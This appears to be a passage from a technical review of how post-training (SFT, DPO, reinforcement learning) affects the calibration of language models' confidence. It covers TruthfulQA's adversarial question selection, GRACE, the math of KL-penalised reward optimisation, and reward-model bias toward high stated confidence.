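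Agreement among samples can't expose a mistake that a model makes nearly every time. When Huang and colleagues drew new answers at a temperature of 0.7, the tuned Mistral and Qwen models repeated the same confident error in about 70% of cases. At a temperature of 1, the repetition rate fell to 44% for Mistral and 50% for Qwen, but agreement was still a poor guide within this group of answers.

### Which differences could explain the disagreement

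| Study | Base and tuned models | Confidence | Marking | Main calibration measure | Effect of tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cole and colleagues | PaLM, Flan-PaLM | String probability; agreement among 10 samples | Exact match | ECE | Mixed for string probability; slightly worse for agreement |
| Tian and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | Share of the most common meaning in 10 samples | Judge model, right or wrong | ECE | Much worse |
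| Wang and Holmes | Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 2 27B | Consistency of one answer with 10 samples | Judge model, graded | Generalised ECE | Slightly worse for Llama except on TruthfulQA; often better for Gemma |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Many, 0.5B to 72B | Share of the most common meaning in 50 samples | Text processing and a judge model | Smooth ECE | Often worse |
| Huang and colleagues | Five pairs, 7B to 14B | Geometric mean of token probabilities | String matching with aliases | Confident errors; ECE | Much worse |

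The choice of model is a likely cause of the disagreement. Wang and Holmes used one method on two models and found that calibration usually got slightly worse in one and often improved in the other. The large study by Nakkiran and colleagues also found that calibration varied widely among tuned models under a single method. Developers tune their models on different data and in different stages, so there is no reason to expect one typical effect.

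The choice of confidence measure also affects the results, particularly the very large effects in the five-pair study. Tuning can raise confidence based on token probabilities just by making the wording more uniform. Measures based on meaning mostly avoid this problem.

Prompts could explain some of the remaining difference. Nakkiran and colleagues gave base and tuned models examples in the same style, while Huang and colleagues gave examples only to the base models. The marking method seems to have less influence on the direction of the effect, since two studies that used judge models reached different conclusions. However, graded scores can make the same error look smaller.

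Another team could easily settle part of this disagreement, because Wang and Holmes published their code and model samples. The team could group the answers from Llama 3.1 70B by meaning and calculate ECE for the most common one, as Tian and colleagues did for Llama 2. If the rise in ECE after tuning remained small, the difference between the models would be the better explanation, but if it grew to 10 or 20 points, the better explanation would be the difference in confidence measure and marking.

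## Why adversarial question sets give different results

In the two Llama comparisons above, Wang and Holmes found that TruthfulQA was the only question set on which tuning made the calibration of Llama 3.1 70B much worse, and Tian and colleagues measured their highest calibration errors on it. Its questions differ from ordinary trivia in how their writers chose them and in the kind of mistake they tend to cause.

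### How TruthfulQA came about

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) measured how often language models repeat false things that people say. They wrote all 817 questions themselves, in 38 categories that include health, law, conspiracies and proverbs. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model replied that you will have seven years of bad luck.

TruthfulQA defines an imitative falsehood as a false answer that the training text makes probable, such as the superstition that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. A model that learned the text better might repeat the superstition more often. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the share of truthful answers fell from 44% for the smallest model to 27% for the largest. Better learning should reduce other kinds of error. For example, GPT-3 answered 14812 when asked for 1241 × 123 (the product is 152,643), but nothing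 in its training text favours that number.

The questions came in two batches. For the first, Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, sampled several answers to each from GPT-3 175B, and removed the questions that it consistently answered correctly. This left 437 "filtered" questions. They then used what they learned to write 380 more, which they did not test on the model.

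An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by replying "I have no comment" to every question. A second score therefore measures whether the answer is informative. The best version of GPT-3 was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%, compared with 94% and 87% for a person with internet access.

Calibration studies usually mark the answers differently. Tian and colleagues asked a judge model whether each answer was equivalent to the reference, so their results are not comparable with published truthfulness scores. Their method could also mark a true answer wrong, because many of the questions have several. For "Where is Walt Disney's body?", one reference answer is that it was cremated and another is that it lies in Glendale, California. A judge that saw only one of these might reject the other,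 which would make a model that was confident in it look overconfident.

The reference answers can also be disputed. One outside checker disagreed with 7% of a sample of 100, and 6% of another person's 250 answers counted as false. Lin and colleagues attribute some of this disagreement to haste and estimate that careful readers would dispute 2% to 6% of their judgements. They reworded 43 questions in response. If the references were wrong for 6% of questions, measured accuracy would be off by at most 6 points. That could hide a small difference between a base model and its tuned version, but it couldn't produce the errors of 40 points or more that tuned models show on this set.

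### What choosing questions by their errors does

Suppose that two models, A and B, answer the same 1,000 questions with 80% confidence in every answer, and each gets 800 right. Both are perfectly calibrated. Someone then builds a hard question set from the 200 questions that A missed, half of which B also missed.

| Questions | Confidence of both models | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|---|
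| All 1,000 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| The 200 that A missed | 80% | 0% | 50% |
| The other 800 | 80% | 100% | 87.5% |

On the hard set, A looks overconfident by 80 points and B by 30, while both look underconfident on the rest. These figures don't measure how well either model is calibrated on ordinary questions.

B does worse on the hard set only because it shares errors with A. If their errors were unrelated, B would get about 80% of the hard set right and would still look calibrated. So a set built against one model doesn't necessarily distort another model's results.

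The TruthfulQA filter was milder in one way, because it kept questions that GPT-3 sometimes got right. But it removed questions that GPT-3 got right every time, which directly changed how well agreement among samples predicted accuracy. Suppose that, for each of 300 candidate questions, GPT-3 had given the same answer every time, and that it had been right on 270 of them. The filter would have removed those 270 and kept the other 30, on which the model's confidence, measured by agreement among samples, was 100% and its accuracy was zero.

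Lin and colleagues published the average truth score, from 0 to 1, for all the questions and for the unfiltered ones. These averages can be used to calculate the score on the filtered questions and see how much the filter mattered for accuracy.

| Model | Filtered questions | Unfiltered questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, used for the filter | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 0.29 | 0.30 |
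| UnifiedQA 2.8B | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Filtering the questions against GPT-3 halved GPT-3's own score but barely changed the scores of GPT-2 and UnifiedQA, so it is unlikely to explain much of the poor calibration of Llama or Claude models on TruthfulQA. The unfiltered questions were still selected in a looser sense, because their writers also meant them to mislead people and models.

Selection can also distort a comparison between a base model and its tuned version. Suppose both answer with 80% confidence and get 80% of the original 1,000 questions right, but the base model shares 80 of A's 200 errors and the tuned model shares 120. Their accuracies on the hard set are then 60% and 40%, so at the same confidence, tuning appears to add 20 points of overconfidence. SimpleQA may have this problem because it selected factual questions that were hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both tuned models, and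 other tuned models may share more of those models' errors than base models do. TruthfulQA filtered its questions with a base model, so any bias there would more likely make the tuned version look better.

### The same models on three question sets

Tian and colleagues measured five tuned models on TriviaQA, SciQ and TruthfulQA. The table gives ECE for two of their measures: agreement among ten samples, and the highest probability the model states when it lists four guesses.

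| Model | Sampled: TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA | Four guesses: TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.216 | 0.432 | 0.075 | 0.151 | 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.181 | 0.409 | 0.072 | 0.048 | 0.274 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 | 0.266 | 0.405 | 0.069 | 0.105 | 0.231 |

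For every model, sampled confidence was most poorly calibrated on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. GPT-4's calibration error was little more than half of GPT-3.5's on TriviaQA, but almost equal to it on TruthfulQA.

Stating four guesses reduced the error on TruthfulQA for all five models. A single stated guess helped four of them, but not Claude 1, whose error was 0.440 with one guess and 0.432 with sampling.

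The results for GPT-4 only partly support the idea that a model notices its false beliefs when asked to state its confidence as a number. Giving four guesses instead of one lowered its calibration error on TruthfulQA from 0.350 to 0.198, but the area under its accuracy-coverage curve, which would rise if its confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, stayed at 0.62. Listing alternatives seems to have lowered GPT-4's confidence in right and wrong answers alike. That helps on any set where a model is overconfident, and it reduced the error on SciQ by an even larger proportion. On TriviaQA, where GPT-4 was already close to calibrated with one guess, listing four slightly increased the error.

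GPT-4's area on TruthfulQA was 0.46 with sampling and 0.62 with a single stated guess, while on TriviaQA sampling gave a slightly larger area. Stated confidence may therefore contain some information about misconceptions that agreement among samples lacks. But the two methods can also produce different answers, and more accurate answers would raise the area on their own.

Wang and Holmes disagree with Tian and colleagues about whether sampling works well on ordinary questions, but both teams found it a poor choice for TruthfulQA.

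### Difficulty

Models may be overconfident on TruthfulQA simply because its questions are hard. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. This can happen without any special bias if confidence falls more slowly than accuracy as questions get harder.

Michael and colleagues tested 11 tuned models for this effect, having registered their main analyses in advance. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school entrance test, where they averaged 59% accuracy, and when judging whether given answers were true. On science questions and reading comprehension, which were easy for the models, all but the smallest model were underconfident. The team decided to compare these sets by difficulty only after seeing the results, and the sets also differ in many other ways.

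They therefore built another test, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. Each question gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached, and the model guesses their age at death. The model also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability comes from US life tables.

| Margin allowed | Mean stated confidence | Actual probability | Difference, in points |
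|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% | +24.6 |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% | −11.5 |

Between these extremes, the actual probability rose by 82 points but confidence rose by only 46. Difficulty alone can therefore turn underconfidence into overconfidence, since these questions don't involve misconceptions and weren't selected on the basis of model failures.

The size of the effect varied widely across models. Michael and colleagues calculated how many points overconfidence rose for each added point of difficulty. A value of 1 means that confidence does not change with difficulty. The average was 0.73 for the six ordinary chat models and 0.17 for the five that reason before answering, and Claude Haiku 3 reached 0.996. If such a model stated 88% confidence on every question, it would be almost calibrated on an easy set and 38 points overconfident on a set where it was right half the time.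 Difficulty alone, without misconceptions, could then account for errors as large as those on TruthfulQA.

Reasoning models may do less well on TruthfulQA than on LifeEval. LifeEval questions include the allowed margin of error, which signals that guessing an age to within a year is hard. A TruthfulQA question about breaking a mirror looks easy, even though it is written to draw out a common superstition.

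Base models provide the main evidence that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. Neither Nakkiran and colleagues nor Kadavath and colleagues found a link between base models' accuracy and their calibration error. Base models were well calibrated even on SimpleQA, which is hard by design, while many tuned models were overconfident on it. The hard-easy effect may therefore occur mostly in tuned models, or mostly when confidence is stated. Michael and colleagues used stated confidence, unlike the other two teams, but tested no base models, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

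### Falsehoods on which the samples agree

Sampled confidence works when ignorance makes a model's answers vary. Suppose a researcher draws ten answers to each of two questions, and the model's most common answer is wrong both times:

| Question | Ten sampled answers | Sampled confidence |
|---|---|---|
| When was a little-known politician born? | Nine different years, one of them twice | 20% |
| What happens if you smash a mirror? | Nine mention bad luck, one mentions broken glass | 90% |

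This model gets both questions wrong, but only the second adds much to its overconfidence. Drawing more samples would not help, because the model gives the superstition a higher probability than the correct answer. This would explain how base models can be calibrated on SimpleQA and still do badly on TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA collects questions that have a popular wrong answer, which obscure facts like those in SimpleQA rarely have.

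Nakkiran and colleagues expected TruthfulQA to be an exception because their theory predicts calibration only on questions whose correct answers resemble the model's training text. If 80% of the passages about broken mirrors mention bad luck, a base model that gives bad luck a probability of 80% matches its training text. But TruthfulQA grades answers by what actually happens to people who break mirrors, so the same 80% is badly overconfident.

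Lin and colleagues ran two experiments to check that the models' errors came from false beliefs in the training text and not from odd phrasing. In one, they changed one to three words of each question to make it ordinary. GPT-3 said that broomsticks can be used for flying, but when asked about mops instead, it said they can be used to clean floors. Larger models were more accurate on these edited questions. In the other experiment, they paraphrased the original questions, and scores barely changed. For example, GPT-3 said that goldfish have a three-second memory in response to both wordings of a question.

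Different models also tend to fail on the same questions. On 25% of the questions, the largest models of four families all gave a false and informative answer. Given their separate error rates, the expected share would be about 18% if their errors were unrelated. The overlap is modest, and it could arise just because some questions are harder than others. It also doesn't show that the four models gave the same false answer, or that any one of them would repeat it across samples, which the explanation requires.

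The Llama 2 70B base model provides better evidence. Given the rise of 0.1 to 0.2 after tuning, its ECE on TruthfulQA must have been about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with at most about 0.05 on TriviaQA. Much of the miscalibration on TruthfulQA therefore existed before tuning, as this explanation predicts.

### When the options are visible

Kadavath and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict all of this. Their large base models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA when the questions came with lettered answer options, and in this format larger models were no less truthful than smaller ones.

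Lin and colleagues also made a multiple-choice version, with very different results. They calculated the probability the model gave each reference answer as a reply to the bare question, without showing it the options. No model did significantly better than guessing, and larger models did worse.

The questions were the same in both cases, so neither the filter nor the choice of topics can explain the contrast by itself. A more likely reason is that a list of options puts the true answer next to the myth. A model that would never have written "the glass breaks" can still rate it as the better answer when it is listed. So the base models may have had information about which beliefs are false that did not show up in their free-form answers.

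The solved examples may have helped too. Kadavath and colleagues took the examples for their few-shot prompts from TruthfulQA, and a few of its questions with their correct answers would teach a model that the popular answer is usually wrong. Lin and colleagues intended the test for prompts without such examples because they suspected that examples would overstate a model's truthfulness in ordinary use.

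### Training that targets misconceptions

The explanations so far cover the level of calibration error on TruthfulQA, but not why tuning would increase it more there than on other sets, as it did for Llama 3.1 70B. Wang and Holmes found that TruthfulQA was also the only set on which tuning significantly improved the answers, which may help explain the difference. Developers want assistants to avoid well-known myths, and by 2022 several early tuned models had already scored higher than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA.

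Training a model to reject myths could raise both its accuracy and its overconfidence. For example, a base model that splits its probability between the myth and the truth might have a mean confidence of 55% and an accuracy of 45%, which makes it overconfident by 10 points. After tuning, it might reject myths with high confidence and answer 60% of questions correctly. But if it also gives its remaining wrong answers with high confidence, its mean confidence might rise to 85%, which makes it overconfident by 25 points.

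This fits the results for Llama 3.1, but it is the least tested of the explanations. Nobody outside Meta knows how much of the tuning data concerned misconceptions. Accuracy could also have gained more because it started low and had more room to improve. And the Llama 2 results don't follow the pattern, because tuning raised ECE by a similar amount on all three sets.

### GRACE and questions that people can answer

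An adversarial question may be hard for everyone, or hard for models but easy for people. TruthfulQA cannot distinguish these cases well because its human score comes from one person. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) introduces a question set and measures both human and model performance on it.

Each of its 243 questions consists of at least five sentences of clues to a single answer, ordered from hardest to easiest. Experienced quiz writers wrote the clues while a screen showed them GPT-3.5's guess and confidence after every sentence. They revised the clues until the model could not guess correctly before the second-to-last sentence, and clues that drew a confident wrong guess were especially welcome. Editors then checked that the clues were accurate and clear to people.

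Seventeen human teams played 93 live matches, 55 against a model (GPT-4, GPT-4o or Mistral 7B Instruct) and 38 against each other. A team could interrupt the question as soon as it felt sure of the answer. The best quarter of the human teams gave early correct answers at more than twice the best model's peak rate. GPT-4 and GPT-4o interrupted with wrong answers far more often than people did, mostly during the early clues.

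Part of the difference may be a selection effect. The models interrupted when their confidence passed thresholds that Sung and colleagues had set using older, non-adversarial questions. A threshold that works on ordinary questions will be too low for questions written to draw confident mistakes.

Their main measure, CalScore, gives more weight to errors that people would be unlikely to catch. At each clue t, let c be the model's confidence, g be 1 if its guess is right and −1 if it is wrong, and h the share of human attempts so far that were correct. The score for a question is

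CalScore = 1 − r(average over clues of (1 − h) × g × c),

where r rescales the average to lie between 0 and 1, and lower is better. A wrong guess at 90% confidence contributes −0.9 before any human team has answered, but only −0.18 once h has reached 0.8.

The weighting is sensible, but CalScore does not measure calibration in the sense that ECE does. Before weighting, an answer with a 60% chance of being right adds 0.12 on average if the model reports 60% confidence (0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.6), and 0.20 if it reports 100%. The score therefore rewards a model for overstating its confidence whenever its answer is more likely right than wrong. A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, never does this.

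GRACE's human results are more useful here than its score because they let a researcher check whether a model is overconfident on clues that people also find hard or only on clues that fool models. However, any adversarial question set will become outdated. Sung and colleagues report that GPT-4 could answer 80% of the questions in a 2019 adversarial set after seeing only 60% of the clues.

### How to tell the explanations apart

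Shared falsehoods explain more of these results than any other factor. They account for a base model's high error on TruthfulQA, good calibration on SimpleQA, and the failure of sampling in particular. Question difficulty probably adds to the error in tuned models whose confidence barely changes with difficulty. But these studies differ in models, prompts and grading, so a few direct comparisons would be more useful than further argument.

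| Comparison | Result that would support an explanation |
|---|---|
| Filtered and unfiltered TruthfulQA questions | Selection: overconfidence is much higher on the filtered ones, above all in models related to GPT-3 |
| TruthfulQA and ordinary questions with the same accuracy | Difficulty: overconfidence is about equal |
| Wrong answers in those two sets | Shared falsehoods: nine or ten of ten samples agree on a wrong answer more often in TruthfulQA |
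| Questions on which the popular belief is true | Training against myths: the tuned model wrongly rejects the belief more often than the base model |

The first comparison is easy to run, but the two groups have only 437 and 380 questions. With accuracy near 50%, the margin of error on the difference in overconfidence is about 7 points, so the comparison could detect only a fairly large effect.

A researcher who tries to match TruthfulQA's accuracy by picking ordinary questions that the model got wrong will recreate the selection effect that the comparison is meant to avoid. It is safer to use a whole group of questions defined beforehand, such as questions about people with few Wikipedia page views, where the model's accuracy happens to be close to its accuracy on TruthfulQA. The base and tuned versions will usually need different groups, because their accuracies differ.

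A researcher could directly measure how question selection affects tuning results by building two sets from one pool of ordinary questions. One set would contain the questions that a base model missed, and the other would contain those that its tuned version missed. A different base model and its tuned version would then answer both sets and the full pool. If the apparent harm from tuning depended on which model was used to filter the questions, published results on SimpleQA would need the same check.

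## How tuning changes the probabilities

Next-token training penalises a model for probabilities that are too high or too low. Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning instead score the answers a model writes, so they can favour a high probability even when the answer is doubtful. This difference explains much of the overconfidence in tuned models, but not all of it, because supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can also harm calibration.

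### Why next-token training favours calibration

The loss in next-token training is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually followed. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 70% on a large group of questions, and that answer is right on 60% of them. Its average loss on whether the favourite is right is

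−(0.6 × ln 0.7 + 0.4 × ln 0.3) = 0.696 nats.

If the model lowered its confidence to 60% and scaled up the probabilities of the other answers in proportion, the loss would fall by about 0.023 nats per question, to 0.673. The model could make this change without learning any new facts, so a long training run should produce it.

Nakkiran and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem that holds for any rule for grouping answers by meaning. An adjustment assigns a number τ between −1 and 1 to each value of c, the model's probability for its most likely meaning. It then multiplies the probability of every string with that meaning by exp(τ) and rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. The theorem states that a model is perfectly calibrated on a distribution of questions if and only if no such adjustment lowers its expected loss on that distribution.

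The reason is short. If the favourite meaning is right in a share a of the questions at confidence c, an adjustment by τ changes the average loss on those questions by

ln(1 − c + c × exp(τ)) − aτ.

The slope of this curve at τ = 0 is c − a. The curve is convex, so its lowest point is at τ = 0 only if c = a, meaning confidence equals accuracy. In the example, τ = −0.44 reduces the confidence from 70% to 60% and lowers the loss by the 0.023 nats.

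### What is proved and what is assumed

The theorem would apply to any model, however it was trained. To conclude that real base models are calibrated, Nakkiran and colleagues need three further steps, none of which they fully prove:

- **Training finds the easy improvements.** They assume that a base model has already made any adjustment that it could easily learn. Earlier theoretical work proves a related result: if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then training slightly larger networks to minimise their loss leaves almost nothing to gain from those adjustments.
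- **The adjustment is easy to learn.** A language model writes one token at a time, so it must shift its first token towards or away from an answer it has not yet written. They prove that a small circuit could do this if the model can tell, at each point, how likely it is to end up with its favourite meaning. They don't prove that training would find the circuit.
- **The test resembles the training text.** The argument applies to the distribution the model was trained on. They assume that pretraining text is varied enough to cover ordinary question sets.

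To test the second step, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, how the model's own final answers would be distributed. They used grade-school mathematics problems and all three answer styles. The models whose answers were easy to predict were also well calibrated. Prediction was hardest when the models reasoned first, because a model usually can't predict its conclusion before working through the problem. This would explain why reasoning upset calibration even in base models. The evidence is a correlation across 15 combinations of model and style on one question set, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't prove it.

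Zhu and colleagues followed a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model through pretraining. Its calibration in predicting the next word improved early and then stayed good while its accuracy kept rising. On MMLU, its calibration kept improving until the last checkpoint, although its accuracy stayed close to chance.

### Why maximising reward is different

In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer y to a question x and receives a reward r(x, y). Training tries to raise the expected reward,

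Σ_y p(y | x) r(x, y).

Expected reward is a weighted average, so moving probability from a lower-scoring answer to a higher-scoring one always raises it. As in the earlier coin example, the best policy is to give the more likely answer every time. The logarithm in the next-token loss prevents this because the loss grows without limit as the probability the model gives to what actually happens approaches zero, whereas expected reward has no such penalty.

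Without any restraint, a model earns the most reward by putting all its probability on correct responses. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) states that the optimum puts all the probability on a single correct response, but splitting it among several correct responses would earn the same reward. A model that reached the optimum would be calibrated on its training questions, because it would be certain and always right. The harm comes on new questions, where the model may stay just as certain without knowing the answer.

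In one experiment, researchers rewarded Qwen3-8B for correct answers to mathematics problems and tested it on a 2024 competition. During training, its mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Overconfidence, which they measured as expected calibration error counting only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Confidence rose by about twice as much as overconfidence, which suggests that better accuracy justified part of the increase. They define confidence as the probability of the whole response, but that would be close to zero for a long solution, so the figures are probably per-token averages.

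### How far a penalty restrains the model

The penalty that keeps a model close to its starting distribution p₀ is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, an average of the log ratio between the new and old probabilities, multiplied by a strength β. For one question, training then maximises

Σ_y p(y) r(y) − β Σ_y p(y) ln(p(y) / p₀(y)).

To find the optimum, define a new distribution that multiplies each starting probability by exp(r(y)/β):

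p*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the objective gives

β ln Z − β Σ_y p(y) ln(p(y) / p*(y)).

The first term does not depend on p. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between p and p*, which is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. The optimum is therefore p*.

Suppose a base model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and that on questions like this one, the first is right 60% of the time. If the first answer's reward is higher by 1 and β is 0.5, its odds are multiplied by exp(2), or about 7.4. Its probability becomes

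0.6 × 7.4 / (0.6 × 7.4 + 0.4) ≈ 0.92.

The model still assigns the highest probability to the same answer, which is still right 60% of the time. Its overconfidence has risen from 0 to 32 points, and its next-token loss from 0.67 to 1.05 nats. Tuning has made the same kind of adjustment as in the theorem, but next-token training would have reversed this one.

The result depends on the reward advantage divided by β:

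| Reward advantage of the first answer | β | Its probability after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.99 |

The last two rows use an unbiased reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model cannot tell these questions apart, the first answer's average advantage is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Even this reward causes overconfidence, which becomes severe when the penalty is weak. Higher confidence would be justified only if the model also learned from the reward which answer is right on each question.

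DPO has the same optimum. It treats β ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) as the reward, which is the formula above rearranged, apart from a constant. If 60% of the comparisons in the training data favour one answer over another, DPO fits a reward advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β at 0.05, the value used in *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), the optimum gives the favoured answer a probability above 99.9%. If every comparison favours the same answer, there is no finite optimum, and further training keeps increasing the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. Real training runs stop well before these limits, so the formula gives the direction of the change more reliably than its size.

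### Which stage does the harm

If the training objective matters this much, SFT, which uses next-token loss, should harm calibration less than preference optimisation does. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on three models from one lineage: the base model Mistral 7B, a version with SFT, and a version with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO model was clearly the worst calibrated.

This comparison changes the training data along with the objective, since the DPO stage used its own preference pairs. *Know When You're Wrong* describes a comparison that comes closer to isolating the objective, in which Qwen3-4B was trained with SFT and with DPO on identical data, using the SFT answers as the preferred answers for DPO. SFT gave well-calibrated confidence, and DPO made calibration worse. However, the starting model was already tuned, and for trivia and mathematics questions the rejected answer was an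 empty string. Such pairs teach the model to prefer the reference answer to an empty one but contain no information about which wrong answers are plausible, so ordinary preference data might have a different effect.

SFT alone can worsen calibration, as it did when Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B on Alpaca. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) fine-tuned Llama, Gemma and Mistral models on Tülu 3's SFT data and found that calibration on MMLU also worsened.

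These findings are compatible with the theorem, which implies calibration only if no simple adjustment of the model's confidence would lower its loss on the test distribution. SFT may fail this condition because its data come from a narrower distribution than pretraining text, and because developers often train on the data several times, which lets the model memorise answers.

Suppose a base model is 60% confident and 60% accurate. Developers fine-tune it until it gives every training answer a probability of 95%, which lowers its training loss to 0.05 nats. If it is equally confident on new questions but still gets only 60% of them right, its loss on those questions rises from 0.67 to 1.23 nats, and it is overconfident by 35 percentage points. A developer who watched only the training loss would think the model had improved.

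Zhu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. More pretraining on a large, varied body of text improved calibration, while more passes through a small instruction set harmed it. Nakkiran and colleagues point to a similar contrast with image classifiers. Developers often keep training these classifiers for accuracy after the loss on new images has started to rise, and the classifiers are sometimes badly overconfident.

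Huang, Lu and Zeng also blame the mismatch between training and test data, and add that fine-tuning makes a model's internal features less varied. They rely on a theorem in which the upper limit on calibration error under new conditions rises as the features become less varied. But the limit can rise without the error rising, and the theorem depends on strong assumptions about how the features are distributed.

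A fairly simple experiment could separate the two causes by measuring calibration after each pass of SFT, both on unused examples from the fine-tuning set and on MMLU. Calibration should get worse only on MMLU if the mismatch is the cause, and on both if memorisation is the cause.

For models that reason, the damage to calibration also depends on when researchers measure confidence. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compares the confidence of models trained by SFT, reinforcement learning and distillation (training on a teacher model's guidance) before, during and after reasoning. The SFT model's confidence was useful for deciding when to stop reasoning early, but less useful for choosing among finished solutions. The model trained by reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before reasoning. A ranking of training stages by the calibration of final answers may therefore not hold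 for other uses of confidence.

### Reward models that favour high confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models favour responses that state high confidence in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They took pairs of better and worse responses from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and added a confidence score to each response. The scores were random whole numbers, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. The table gives percentages calculated from the counts for two reward models and for Tülu 2 DPO 7B, a language model whose probabilities also define a reward.

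| Comparison | ArmoRM | Llama 3 8B reward model | Tülu 2 DPO 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same better response: high score wins | 97% | 97% | 60% |
| Same worse response: high score wins | 87% | 94% | 59% |
| No scores: worse response wins | 8% | 17% | 25% |
| Worse response with high score beats better one with low score | 59% | 52% | 36% |

The second row is the clearest evidence of bias. A reward model that favoured calibration would reward a worse response more when it had a low score, but all three usually rewarded it more when it had a high one. For ArmoRM, the scores reversed most of its rankings of the responses.

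If such a bias gives a high confidence score a bonus of b whether the answer is right or wrong, then under the KL-penalised formula, training multiplies the odds of stating a high score by exp(b/β). Stated confidence then rises on all answers and becomes less useful for identifying errors.

Leng and colleagues tested this by training models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF. Ordinary PPO, with prompts that did not ask for confidence, raised the ECE of stated confidence in only 11 of 24 comparisons with the SFT models. They then asked for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn training prompts, so that the biased reward model would have scores to reward. ECE was higher than with ordinary PPO in 9 of 12 comparisons for Llama 3 8B, but in only 6 of 12 for Mistral 7B. For Llama 3 8B, ECE on TruthfulQA with direct answers rose from 0.425 to 0.548.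 On two other datasets, its ECE and accuracy added up to exactly 1 and its AUROC was 0.5, which implies that the model stated full confidence in every answer.

The bias can therefore inflate stated confidence when training includes statements of confidence, but it doesn't explain why ordinary PPO had mixed effects. The experiment expressed confidence as explicit numbers, so it is only indirect evidence that reward models favour a confident tone. Also, a worse response in RewardBench is not always factually wrong.

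### How the distribution narrows from stage to stage

Huang and colleagues also measured the entropy of the first answer token's probabilities after each training stage, and the margin between the two most likely tokens. Entropy is low when a few tokens have most of the probability. The margin is the difference between the two tokens' logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities). This difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The last two columns show the averages converted into more familiar quantities.

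| Model | Entropy, in nats | Margin | Equally likely tokens with the same entropy | Ratio of top two probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 3.15 | 1.59 | 23 | 4.9 |
| after SFT | 1.98 | 1.47 | 7 | 4.3 |
| after DPO | 0.70 | 3.85 | 2 | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 3.63 | 1.26 | 38 | 3.5 |
| after SFT | 2.82 | 1.47 | 17 | 4.3 |
| after DPO | 2.15 | 1.78 | 9 | 5.9 |
| after reinforcement learning | 1.94 | 2.02 | 7 | 7.6 |

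Huang and colleagues conclude that SFT narrows the distribution and preference optimisation then widens the margin of the chosen answer. The Mistral lineage follows this pattern closely, since SFT cut the number of plausible first tokens without favouring the top one more, and DPO then raised the top token's advantage about elevenfold. In the Llama lineage, every stage narrowed the distribution and widened the margin to some extent, and DPO widened the margin only slightly more than SFT did.

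First-token results are easier to interpret for the Llama lineage, whose answers stayed about three tokens long, than for the Mistral model, whose answers averaged at least 29 tokens after DPO. Some of the fall in entropy in both lineages may come from the models learning the answer format, which would be harmless.

### Where in the network the margin appears

A language model processes text through a series of layers, 32 in Mistral 7B. The logit lens takes an intermediate layer's output and applies the final step that normally turns the last layer's output into token probabilities, as if the model had stopped there. Huang and colleagues used it to find the layer at which the model's eventual first token became the most probable and remained so through the last layer.

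They applied it to answers with a final confidence of at least 95%. In tuned Mistral 7B, the winning token took a lasting lead at layer 28.4 on average when the answer was wrong and 27.3 when it was right. The margin stayed near zero through layer 26, then passed 4 within a few layers. Wrong answers therefore gained their margin late in the network, with no early sign that distinguished them from right ones.

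When the tuned model was confidently wrong, the first token of the correct answer was its top-ranked token in only 3.8% of cases, and often ranked far lower. For Mistral 7B, the correct answer's median rank was 6 on TriviaQA but 42 on PopQA, which has more obscure subjects. Simply reducing the top token's probability would therefore seldom produce the right answer on obscure questions, though it could still lower the model's confidence.

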